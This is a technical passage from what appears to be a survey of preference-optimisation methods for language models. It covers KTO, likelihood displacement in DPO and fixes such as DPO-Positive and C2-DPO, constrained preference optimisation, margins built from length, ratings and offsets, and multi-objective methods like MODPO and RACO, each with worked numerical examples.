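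KTO can learn from a response's absolute quality, which a good-or-bad mark records and a pair leaves out. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not use this advantage in most of their experiments, where they split existing pairs and marked every preferred response good and every dispreferred response bad. Splitting adds no information and can introduce errors, because the better of two bad responses is marked good.

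*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tests whether KTO depends on paired data. Training on only one response per prompt cut one dataset by 72 per cent, and the KTO model beat the dataset's own target responses 63 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, so the safest reading is that KTO did about as well with much less data. In another test, KTO still matched DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with 90 per cent of the good examples discarded and the rest given more weight.

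Information about the strength of a preference can also come from a second model. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, identifies the explicit preference model used between rounds as a key factor in why repeated rounds of DPO usually outperform a single offline run. Zhang's method, DP3O, first trains such a model and then trains the policy on that model's estimated probabilities instead of hard labels, so a pair can count as 55 or 95 per cent certain. These percentages come from the preference model's generalisation across other pairs and from its pretraining, not from annotators, so they are only as reliable as that model.

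## Which constraints stop preferred responses from losing probability?

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so training can reduce the loss while making the preferred response less likely. In the running example, the reference model's log-probabilities are −50 for the preferred response and −48 for the dispreferred one. Suppose training moves the policy's log-probabilities from −49 and −52 to −55 and −60. The preferred response is now about 148 times less likely than under the reference model, but the dispreferred response has fallen further, so the gap rises from 5 to 7 and the loss falls from 0.474 to 0.403.

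Researchers call a preferred response's loss of probability *likelihood displacement*. A policy's probabilities sum to one, so when the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, it must go to other responses, which annotators may never have compared with them. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

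### How often it happens, and when it is a fault

Displacement is common. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites fourteen other papers that report it and finds the same decline in its own DPO runs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the likelihoods of both preferred and dispreferred responses fall sharply on test data after DPO, so the effect isn't limited to the training pairs. It identifies similarity between the two responses in a pair as an important cause. If the network represents them in nearly the same way, lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, catastrophic displacement occurred even without long shared passages, when training used a single prompt and one-token responses.

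A preferred response should sometimes lose probability. Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, a kind of average reward over the reference model's responses. If both responses in a pair have rewards below this threshold, the ideal policy makes both less likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, to a first approximation, a single DPO training step changes a response's log-probability in proportion to how much more often it wins its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict. A response that wins one comparison but loses several others can therefore lose probability for good reason. The loss is harmful when probability moves to worse responses, but the usual measure, the average log-probability of preferred responses, doesn't show when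 this happens.

### Why the loss allows it

Let $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ be the log of the ratio between policy and reference probability for the preferred and dispreferred response, so that $\Delta = \rho^+ - \rho^-$. The loss sets a target for $\Delta$ but not for $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ individually. If the dataset compared every possible response, the requirement that probabilities sum to one would determine the individual values. With two responses per prompt, almost all of the probability belongs to other responses, so this requirement hardly restricts $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$.

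Asadi and colleagues give a more specific explanation. They replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with one that covers only the responses in the dataset, and prove that the usual derivation still leads to exactly the DPO loss. Unlike the full KL divergence, this penalty can be negative, so a policy can improve its score by making both responses less likely.

At the optimum of the altered problem, each response in the dataset satisfies

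$$\rho = \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta} - 1,$$

where $\lambda(x)$, the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one, is at least as large as the highest reward of any response outside the dataset. Unless a response in the dataset beats every response outside it, $\rho$ is therefore −1 or lower, which means that the response keeps at most 37 per cent of its reference probability. With only two responses in the dataset, some unseen response will usually be better than both.

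This proof doesn't show which policy training approaches, because the same loss follows from two objectives with different optimal policies. The altered problem also assumes that the policy can find the best unseen response, but DPO has no information about which one that is. When Asadi and colleagues sampled 32 responses per test prompt from trained models, a larger beta still gave a smaller KL divergence from the reference model, so the policy doesn't drift freely in practice. The safest conclusion is that the loss permits displacement, and that the network and the training procedure determine how much occurs.

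### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest repair is to reward the policy for keeping the preferred response likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\big].$$

The extra term is ordinary supervised training on preferred responses, weighted by $\alpha$. In the running example, moving the preferred response's log-probability from −49 to −55 adds $6\alpha$ to this term and lowers the DPO loss by 0.071, so the displaced policy has the higher total loss for any $\alpha$ above about 0.012. (If the term is averaged per token, a 50-token response needs an $\alpha$ of about 0.6.) Like ORPO's imitation term, it assumes that the preferred response is worth copying, and it keeps pushing that response's probability up after the policy has learned the pair.

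The available comparison doesn't favour supervised terms, but it isn't a clean test of them. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ten preference methods and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model. ORPO, RRHF, contrastive preference optimisation and SLiC-HF, which all include a supervised term, scored between 15.1 and 17.3 per cent, against 25.1 for DPO. These four methods also leave out the reference model, but that doesn't by itself explain the gap, because SimPO leaves it out too and scored 25.9 without a supervised term. The losses differ in other ways as well, and none of the four is simply DPO with a supervised term added.

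### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the preferred response has fallen below its reference probability. It subtracts the shortfall inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\Delta - \omega\max(0,\,-\rho^+)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The displaced policy has a shortfall of 5, so a weight $\omega$ of 1 reduces its effective gap from 7 to 2. Its loss rises to 0.598, above the 0.474 of the policy at −49 and −52.

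The penalty discourages the preferred response from losing probability but doesn't prevent it. While the preferred response is below its reference probability, the effective gap equals $(1+\omega)\rho^+ - \rho^-$, which can still grow if the dispreferred response falls fast enough. For example, if $\rho^+$ stays at −5 and $\rho^-$ reaches −30, the loss falls to 0.127. With a larger $\omega$, the dispreferred response has to fall further to offset the same drop in the preferred one, but it still can.

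### C2-DPO: fixing what the pair holds together

Constrained controlled DPO (C2-DPO), from Asadi and colleagues, ties the two probabilities together. For some increasing function $\varphi$, it requires

$$\varphi\big(\pi(y^+)\big)+\varphi\big(\pi(y^-)\big) = \varphi\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)\big)+\varphi\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)\big).$$

The right-hand side doesn't change during training, so the probabilities of the two responses can't both fall. If the gap is also positive, the preferred response must end above its reference probability and the dispreferred response must end below its own.

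Asadi and colleagues try two functions. With the logarithm, the constraint becomes $\rho^+ + \rho^- = 0$, so a gap of 7 puts the running example at −46.5 and −51.5. With the identity function, the pair's total probability stays constant, so the preferred response can gain only the probability that the dispreferred response loses. In the running example, the preferred response's probability can increase by at most a factor of 8.4, and a gap of 7 puts the pair at about −47.9 and −52.9.

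Neither version imposes the constraint exactly. Training adds a penalty for breaking it, which for the logarithm gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2-DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\rho^+ + \rho^-)^2\big].$$

The identity version penalises the squared change in the log of the pair's total probability. Both versions need only log-probabilities that DPO already computes. The proof about which way the probabilities move applies to the exact constraint, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't guarantee an increase in the preferred response's probability.

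The size of $\lambda$ therefore matters. The table gives each loss for the two policies in the running example, using Asadi and colleagues' value of 0.0002 for C2-DPO and illustrative weights for the other methods.

| Loss | Policy at −49 and −52 | Policy at −55 and −60 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.403 |
| DPO with likelihood term ($\alpha$ = 0.02) | 1.454 | 1.503 |
| DPO-Positive ($\omega$ = 1) | 0.474 | 0.598 |
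| C2-DPO, logarithm | 0.476 | 0.461 |
| C2-DPO, identity | 0.474 | 0.413 |

At this setting, C2-DPO still gives the displaced policy the lower loss. The penalty is squared, so it affects large displacements far more. If both log ratios were ten times as large, at −50 and −120, the logarithmic penalty would be 5.8, far more than widening the gap could reduce the DPO loss. C2-DPO therefore prevents only extreme displacement.

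The logarithmic constraint also has a drawback that Asadi and colleagues don't consider. It requires the two implicit rewards to average zero, but under the RLHF solution they do so only if the pair's average reward equals $\beta\log Z(x)$. When both responses are bad, the ideal policy lowers the probability of both, which conflicts with the constraint.

The main experiments fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the resulting models' answers with those of a DPO model on 200 held-out prompts, over ten random seeds. Both functions beat DPO, whether the penalty was squared or absolute, and the logarithm did best. C2-DPO also scored highest on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions scored by GPT-4, ahead of DPO, DPO-Positive and two methods that pull the implicit rewards towards fixed values of +½ and −½. It also beat DPO with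 a 13-billion-parameter Olmo model and on summaries of Reddit posts. The consistency is encouraging, and Asadi and colleagues did not tune $\lambda$ separately for each version. However, 200 prompts is a small sample even with ten seeds, and language models did all of the judging.

*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, keeps both theoretical claims and describes the improvements over DPO as practical. It is still largely unknown where the displaced probability goes. The 2025 version leaves a systematic study of which unseen responses gain probability to future work, so the experiments can't establish whether the constraint helps by preventing catastrophic displacement or for some other reason.

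### Are DPO and RLHF only conditionally equivalent?

A preferred response can also gain probability and still be less likely than the dispreferred one. This is the failure that Yang and colleagues address. Let $D = \log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \log\pi(y^-\mid x)$ be the policy's own preference between the two, $D_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's, and $\delta r$ the true difference in reward. The RLHF-optimal policy has

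$$D^* = D_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\delta r}{\beta},$$

which is positive only if $D_{\text{ref}} > -\delta r/\beta$. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective if and only if this condition holds for every pair.

To test the claim, suppose that a fraction $p$ of annotators choose $y^+$. The expected DPO loss for the pair is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

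and its minimum lies where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that means $\beta\Delta = \delta r$, which is exactly the RLHF solution. The sign of $D^*$ never enters. If 52 per cent of annotators choose the preferred response in the running example, $\delta r$ is 0.08 and the optimal gap is 0.8. Both methods then take $D$ from −2 to −1.2, and both still favour the dispreferred response.

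Yang and colleagues reach a different answer because the two halves of their proof treat the labels differently. They use the Bradley–Terry frequencies, as above, to show that the methods agree when the condition holds. To show that the methods disagree when it fails, they start from the RLHF optimum, widen the gap slightly and observe that the DPO loss falls. But that calculation counts only labels in which $y^+$ won, and with one-sided labels, widening the gap always reduces the loss, even for pairs that meet the condition. The proof therefore reproduces DPO's known tendency to overfit unanimous labels, which IPO was designed to fix. This overfitting also pushes the policy towards the preferred response, whereas the theorem is meant to explain the opposite failure.

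In their appendices, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution into the Bradley–Terry model is valid whatever the sign of $D^*$, and that RLHF also favours the dispreferred response in these cases. They still distinguish the two methods because the trade-off is explicit in RLHF but hidden by DPO's falling loss. That is a good reason to monitor $D$ during training, but the failure comes from the KL-regularised objective that both methods share. A developer who wants to avoid it needs a smaller beta, a better reference model or a new objective.

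The complaint does partly concern DPO's training, because the gradient weight shrinks as the gap grows, so progress can stall before a badly misordered pair changes order. This hardly matters in the running example, where the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.45 by the time $D$ reaches zero. But if the reference model favours the dispreferred response by 47 units, the weight is about 0.01 when $D$ reaches zero.

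Such large differences are common. In Yang and colleagues' dataset, $D_{\text{ref}}$ has a standard deviation of 46.7, and 45.5 per cent of pairs violate the condition at a beta of 0.1. However, the average correction $\delta r/\beta$ was only 0.20. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this would mean that annotators choose the preferred response 50.5 per cent of the time, so the reward scores were probably on a different scale. If annotators chose it 90 per cent of the time, the correction would be 22, and the violation rate would be closer to 28 per cent, assuming the differences are roughly normally distributed. Differences in response length also affect $D_{\text{ref}}$, so a good policy probably does not always need to give the preferred response the higher total probability.

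### The constrained method and its results

Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[D]$ to the RLHF objective. From the conditions for an optimum, they derive DPO with a margin that varies from pair to pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta - m)\big], \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

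The exact margin contains the optimal policy's probabilities, which are unknown, so Yang and colleagues substitute the reference model's. They prove that a large enough $\gamma$ makes the optimal policy favour the preferred response in every training pair.

The derivation has serious problems. Since $D$ contains $-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)$, the new term grows without limit as the dispreferred response's probability approaches zero, while the reward and the KL divergence stay finite. The objective therefore has no maximum for any positive $\gamma$, and the conditions can identify at best a local solution. The proof that the approximation is accurate also requires $\gamma$ to be at most $\beta p_{\min}/(2e)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest reference probability of any response in the dataset. The guarantee needs a $\gamma$ above this limit if any pair misses the condition by more than $1/e$, or about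 0.37, units of log-probability. Yang and colleagues reply that the guarantee concerns the loss's own optimum and doesn't depend on the approximation, but then the guarantee no longer comes from the constrained RLHF problem.

The implementation probably rescales the probabilities in the formula. For the running example, the limit on $\gamma$ is below $10^{-23}$, but the experiments used 0.25. Without rescaling, that value would give a margin of about $10^{21}$, which would fix every gradient weight at 1 and make the exact value of $\gamma$ irrelevant. But the length-controlled win rate rose from 26.5 per cent at a $\gamma$ of 0.10 to 34.0 per cent at 0.25. Per-token averages, for example, would give a margin of about 1.2 for responses of 50 and 65 tokens, similar to the margins used in SimPO.

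The measured gains are modest with an ordinary reference model and large with a deliberately damaged one. The damaged models were first fine-tuned on rejected responses from 20 to 40 per cent of the data. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests. The last three rows use a newer judge, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the first row.

| Test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (per cent) | DPO | Constrained preference optimisation |
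|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 25.1 | 26.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 28.9 | 32.6 |
| IFEval (instruction following), strict accuracy | 34.0 | 35.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, reference damaged with 20% of data | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, reference damaged with 30% of data | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, reference damaged with 40% of data | 16.0 | 24.3 |

On Arena-Hard, the 90 per cent intervals for the two methods don't overlap, but SimPO, at 30.0 per cent, has an interval that overlaps with both. The results with damaged models are the strongest evidence for the method, and they support its use when the reference model is poor.

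Another experiment makes the theoretical explanation less convincing. Yang and colleagues trained DPO with $D_{\text{ref}}$ set to zero wherever it was negative, which removes the negative targets that they blame for the failure. This version reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9 per cent, against 34.0 for the full method under the same judge. Much of the full method's benefit must come from something else, perhaps a well-sized margin that keeps gradients strong.

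Yang and colleagues also derive a version with a hard constraint, which requires $D$ to be at least some positive $\gamma$ for every training pair. For a single pair, the exact solution raises $D$ to $\gamma$ if ordinary RLHF would leave it lower, and otherwise changes nothing. Because the true reward difference is unknown, they assume the worst case of zero and add a margin of about $\beta\max(0, \gamma - D_{\text{ref}})$ to the loss. This usually raises $D$ more than necessary. With a $\gamma$ of 1 and a true reward difference of 0.5 in the running example, RLHF already satisfies the constraint with a $D$ of 3, but the conservative target is 6. They call the result equivalent to constrained RLHF, but they prove only that $D$ is at least as large. They have not tested this version experimentally.

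Neither version prevents likelihood displacement, because both losses, like DPO's, depend on the policy only through the difference between the two log-probabilities. The displaced policy at −55 and −60 has a $D$ of 5, so it satisfies a constraint that $D$ be positive. A developer who wants to rank the responses correctly and keep the preferred response's probability stable needs both a margin and a separate term such as C2-DPO's.

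### What ordinary training does to the derivation

All of these arguments concern optimal policies, which real training rarely reaches. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* that the limits of ordinary training can obscure DPO's connection to RLHF. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains why. DPO's derivation assumes that any policy can be chosen, but early stopping, weight decay, dropout and limited network capacity all restrict the choice. With one pass over the data at a fixed learning rate, for example, training can reach only the policies within a certain number of steps of the starting point. The best policy in that set generally doesn't satisfy the formula that links a reward to its optimal policy, so substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model no longer recovers the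 reward.

How much this matters depends on what DPO is compared with. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal solutions even when the set of policies is restricted. This can hold only if the reward model is restricted to match. A separate reward network normally has no such restriction, and Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example shows that DPO can then do worse. The theorem also compares only optimal solutions, so it doesn't cover a run that stops early. *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization*, whose abstract is nearly identical to that of Kong and colleagues' paper, states that the reparameterisation "no longer holds" under such constraints. Kong and colleagues' milder wording fits the evidence better, because the equivalence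 holds under some restrictions but not others.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* rederives DPO as an estimation problem with Gaussian noise, related to compressive sensing, the recovery of a signal from few measurements. This derivation doesn't require the policy to be the unrestricted optimum of any objective. It shows that the DPO loss can be justified without RLHF, but it isn't meant as a realistic account of annotators, since the paper acknowledges that binary preferences aren't Gaussian.

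Early stopping and a low learning rate may help limit likelihood displacement. The DPO loss doesn't constrain the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses, so these limits on training are among the few things that keep it near its starting value. A penalty such as C2-DPO's constrains it explicitly and still applies if a developer trains for longer.

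## How are scores and further objectives added to a preference loss?

The margin in Yang and colleagues' constrained preference optimisation came from one term in the RLHF objective. The same algebra works for any score a developer can compute for a response, such as its length, an annotator's rating or the output of a harmlessness classifier. If the developer adds the score to the reward and repeats the DPO derivation, the score appears in the loss as a margin.

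### From a second score to a margin

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward behind the annotators' choices, and $g(x,y)$ the second score, already multiplied by whatever weight the developer gives it. The policy should now maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)+g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the RLHF objective with $r+g$ in place of $r$, so the exact solution has the same form as before: each response's reference probability, multiplied by $e^{(r+g)/\beta}$ and rescaled. Solving for the annotators' reward gives

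$$r(x,y)=\beta\rho^*-g(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\rho^*$ is the log of the ratio between the optimal policy's and the reference model's probability for the response.

The annotators' choices still depend on $r$ alone, so this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry model. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, as in DPO, but the two values of $g$ do not. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta-m)\big],\qquad m=g(x,y^+)-g(x,y^-).$$

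If the second score favours the preferred response, the margin is positive and the gap must grow further before the gradient fades; if it favours the dispreferred response, the margin is negative and the gradient fades at a smaller gap. At the optimum, $\beta\Delta$ equals the difference in $r$ plus the difference in $g$, so the second score is traded off against $r$ and does not impose a limit.

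If annotators already favour what $g$ measures, the combined reward includes it twice. In the extreme case, $g = \alpha r$, where $r$ is the annotators' reward. The combined reward is then $(1+\alpha)r$, and the optimal policy is the one ordinary DPO would reach with $\beta$ divided by $1+\alpha$.

### Length as the second score

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, set $g=-\alpha|y|$, a fixed charge for every token. The loss becomes

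$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\alpha|y^+|-\alpha|y^-|\big)\big].$$

The length term discourages long answers, even though the preferred response's length has a plus sign in front of it. When the preferred response is longer, the term brings the loss closer to zero, so the pair contributes less to training. In the running example, $\beta\Delta$ is 0.5, the preferred response has 50 tokens and the other has 65. Adding the term with an $\alpha$ of 0.05 raises the gradient weight from 0.378 to 0.562. If the lengths were swapped, the weight would fall to 0.223.

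When $\alpha$ is 0.01, a response 100 tokens longer than another needs a reward advantage of 1 to make up for its length, which corresponds to 73 per cent of annotators choosing the longer response.

Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred responses were only slightly longer on average than the dispreferred ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. Ordinary DPO nevertheless produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Adding the margin brought lengths back close to those of the supervised model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers, win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

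In a second comparison, policies trained with a low beta and the length margin wrote answers as long as those of ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.5. Their win rates were nearly 20 per cent better on dialogue and nearly 15 per cent better on summaries, but they had also moved significantly further from the reference model. The margin evidently lets a developer lower beta without getting much longer answers, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of controlling length from that of a lower beta.

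*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the loss computes each response's likelihood, so that length affects it less. It reports better performance with outputs 10 to 40 per cent shorter.

### Offsets and ratings

A margin can also supply the strength of a preference, which a pairwise label leaves out. In DPO with an offset, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, set the margin to

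$$m=\alpha f\big(\text{score}(x,y^+)-\text{score}(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $f$ is an increasing function and the scores come from a classifier or from annotators. A pair in which one response is toxic and the other is polite then needs a larger gap than a pair that differs in a synonym. Some safety methods use the same device with a penalty for unsafe responses.

Amini and colleagues justify the offset with a statistical argument. If each response's implicit reward carries Gumbel-distributed noise, the probability that the preferred response's noisy reward is higher is exactly $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. DPO maximises this probability. The offset version maximises the probability that the preferred response's noisy reward is higher by at least $m$, which is $\sigma(\beta\Delta-m)$.

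The derivation above implies that if the score is the same reward that produced the labels and $f$ leaves it unchanged, the reward counts twice, so with unlimited labels the method gives the same policy as DPO with a smaller beta. Any real advantage must come when data is limited, because a score shows how much better one response is than another, which a few labels cannot. This fits Amini and colleagues' finding that the offset helps most when pairs are scarce.

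Amini and colleagues test for two goals, a high reward and a low KL divergence. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, along which improving on one goal means giving up some of the other. When they steered film reviews towards positive sentiment, the offset method produced all the points on the front with 5,000 pairs, 66 per cent with 7,500 and all of them with 10,000. For avoiding toxic text, its share was 100 per cent with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57 per cent with 10,000. The method usually found the best trade-offs, but these shares don't measure how much better they were.

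Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, work out how far a developer should trust the scores. Their first method, RDPO, adds a rating $\hat r$ to the reward and obtains the margin

$$m=\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\big[\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)\big].$$

Choosing a smaller $\beta_1$ means trusting the ratings more. With both coefficients at 0.1, the margin equals the rating gap. A rating gap of 2 then raises the running pair's gradient weight from 0.378 to 0.818, while a gap of 0.2 raises it only to 0.426.

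Viano and colleagues prove a bound on the trained policy's shortfall that depends on the smaller of two errors, DPO's own estimation error and the error in the ratings. Good ratings therefore speed up learning, without any harm from bad ones. However, the theorem requires $\beta_1$ to be chosen from the ratio of the two errors, and a developer usually knows neither. The shortfall is also relative to an RLHF objective with a smaller KL coefficient, $\beta\beta_1/(\beta+\beta_1)$. Because of the same double counting, RDPO with both coefficients at 0.1 and accurate ratings aims for the policy that DPO would reach at a $\beta$ of 0.05.

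Their second method, ML-RDPO, avoids double counting by treating the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the annotators' own reward. It leaves the DPO term alone and adds a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\frac{\big(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)-\beta\Delta\big)^2}{2V},$$

where $V$ is the assumed variance of the noise. Because the terms are separate, some pairs can lack ratings. The proof for this method also shows where ratings help most. The known error bounds for DPO grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, because annotators agree almost unanimously about any large difference and their labels can't reveal how large it is. With accurate ratings, the bound grows only polynomially.

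In the main experiments, Viano and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, and compared the results with GPT-4's answers on two benchmarks. RDPO did best in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and second or third in the others. ML-RDPO did best in two. When Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in up to 30 per cent of pairs, RDPO's performance barely declined at a $\beta_1$ of 1/10 but fell quickly at 1/40. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings.

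Most methods used a beta of 0.1, but RDPO's effective beta was lower, which may explain some of its advantage over DPO. ML-RDPO used a $V$ of 1/100, so the squared term outweighs the label so heavily that each pair's optimum lies within 0.01 of the rating gap. The method therefore learns almost entirely from ratings, yet it did better than a ratings-only baseline, perhaps because the baseline's learning rate was ten times lower.

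### Several objectives: MODPO

With two goals that conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, there is no single best policy, and different users may want different points on the Pareto front. Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, gives each objective a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and maximises the weighted sum of rewards. Take two objectives, with preference labels for the first and a reward model for the second. The combined reward contains $w_1r_1$, but the annotators' choices depend on the whole of $r_1$, so solving for $r_1$ divides everything by $w_1$:

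$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\Delta-\frac{w_2}{w_1}\big[r_2(x,y^+)-r_2(x,y^-)\big]\right)\right].$$

With more objectives, the margin contains the weighted sum of the reward differences for all the other objectives. The developer first fits a reward model for each objective except the labelled one, then trains one policy for each choice of weights. The same reward models work for every policy, so each additional policy takes about as much compute as a DPO run.

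A simpler alternative, which needs no reward model, computes a DPO loss for each objective from that objective's labels and minimises the weighted sum of the losses. The two approaches have different optima. Suppose the first objective's reward is 1 higher for response A than for response B, so that 73 per cent of its labels favour A, and the second's is 3 higher for B, so that only 5 per cent of its labels favour A. With equal weights, MODPO averages the rewards and reaches a $\beta\Delta$ of −1. The weighted loss averages the percentages, giving 39 per cent, which corresponds to a $\beta\Delta$ of only −0.45. Averaging percentages understates strong preferences because a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100.

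Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with RLHF on the same weighted rewards, using a safety dataset and a question-answering dataset. They trained policies at several weights and plotted the resulting fronts. In the safety test with simulated labels, where the true rewards are known, MODPO's front was at least as good as RLHF's. It beat the weighted loss and a method that averages the parameters of two separately trained DPO models. RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, possibly because a policy can easily score well by refusing to answer. Each MODPO policy took 4.0 GPU hours on the safety task, compared with 13.8 for RLHF. On question answering, MODPO took 9.4 hours and RLHF took 34.0. The question-answering result is weaker evidence of quality, since the policies were scored with the same reward models used in training.

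Weighted sums can miss part of a front. For example, three policies might score (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9) for helpfulness and harmlessness. None dominates another, so all three are on the front, but no choice of weights selects the middle one. At equal weights it scores 5, and the others score 5.5. This wouldn't matter if the policy could be any distribution over responses, because an equal mixture of the other two would score (5.5, 5.5) and dominate the middle one. But a network with limited capacity may be unable to represent that mixture.

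### Does the loss stall when the second score disagrees?

Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) propose a different way to add such goals in *Unified Preference Optimization*. They object that MODPO always raises the probability of the response labelled as preferred and lowers that of the other, even when the second score is higher for the other. If the label and the score disagree strongly, the gradient weight approaches zero and training stalls.

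Both observations are correct for a single label. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.731, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and the second score favours B by 3. If both count in full, the combined gap is −2 and the policy should move towards B. If the dataset has a single label, which favours A, the margin is −3 and the initial gradient weight is $\sigma(-3)$, or 0.047, compared with 0.5 in DPO. The policy then moves slowly towards A, which is the wrong direction, and has no finite point at which to stop.

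The objection fails once labels appear in both directions. When an annotator chooses B, the margin is +3 and the weight is 0.953. Although A wins 73 per cent of the comparisons, the average initial push is

$$0.731\times0.047-0.269\times0.953=-0.22,$$

which points towards B. As in ordinary DPO, the push disappears once the policy's predicted share of choices for A matches the share in the labels. The margin changes the prediction to $\sigma(\beta\Delta+3)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in favour of A. Training balances when this equals 0.731, which happens at a $\beta\Delta$ of exactly −2.

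The table compares DPO, the logistic loss with the margin, and a squared loss with the same margin. The squared loss has the form of RIPO, the version of IPO that Viano and colleagues derive for ratings. Each entry is the optimal value of $\beta\Delta$, where a positive value favours A.

| Labels for the pair | DPO | Logistic loss with margin | Squared loss with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, choosing A | No finite optimum, towards A | No finite optimum, towards A | −2.5 |
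| Both directions, 73.1% choosing A | 1 | −2 | −2.77 |

Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so the result depends on whether the network generalises across similar pairs. If it does, the 27 per cent of comparisons won by responses like B supply most of the gradient and move the policy in the right direction. This becomes harder as the second objective gains weight. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the same disagreement gives a margin of −12 when A wins, and a gradient weight of about six in a million. The policy then learns from such pairs almost entirely through the minority of labels.

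The objection is strongest when labels are one-sided for a reason other than a large reward. If a developer collects several labels per pair and keeps only the majority's choice, 73 per cent becomes 100 per cent and the opposing push disappears. Keeping the percentages, using probabilities from a separate preference model or using the squared loss would avoid this. The squared loss has a finite target, so even a single label for A leads to a $\beta\Delta$ of −2.5 and moves the policy towards B from the first step.

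Zhou and colleagues point out that MODPO can run on random labels when no real ones exist. This works in principle because random labels favour each response half the time, which makes the optimum equal to the second score's own gap, −3 in the example. The policies in their main experiments changed with the weights, so disagreement between objectives doesn't generally stop MODPO from learning.

### Combining gradients instead of scores

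Training on a weighted sum of losses can improve one objective while harming another. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RACO, that tries to avoid this by changing each training step. It needs preference labels for every objective but no reward models.

At each step, RACO computes the gradient of each objective's DPO loss and the weighted sum of these gradients, $g_0$. It then chooses the direction that makes the smallest improvement across objectives as large as possible, while differing from $g_0$ by at most a fraction $c$ of $g_0$'s length. This is an existing technique called conflict-averse gradient descent.

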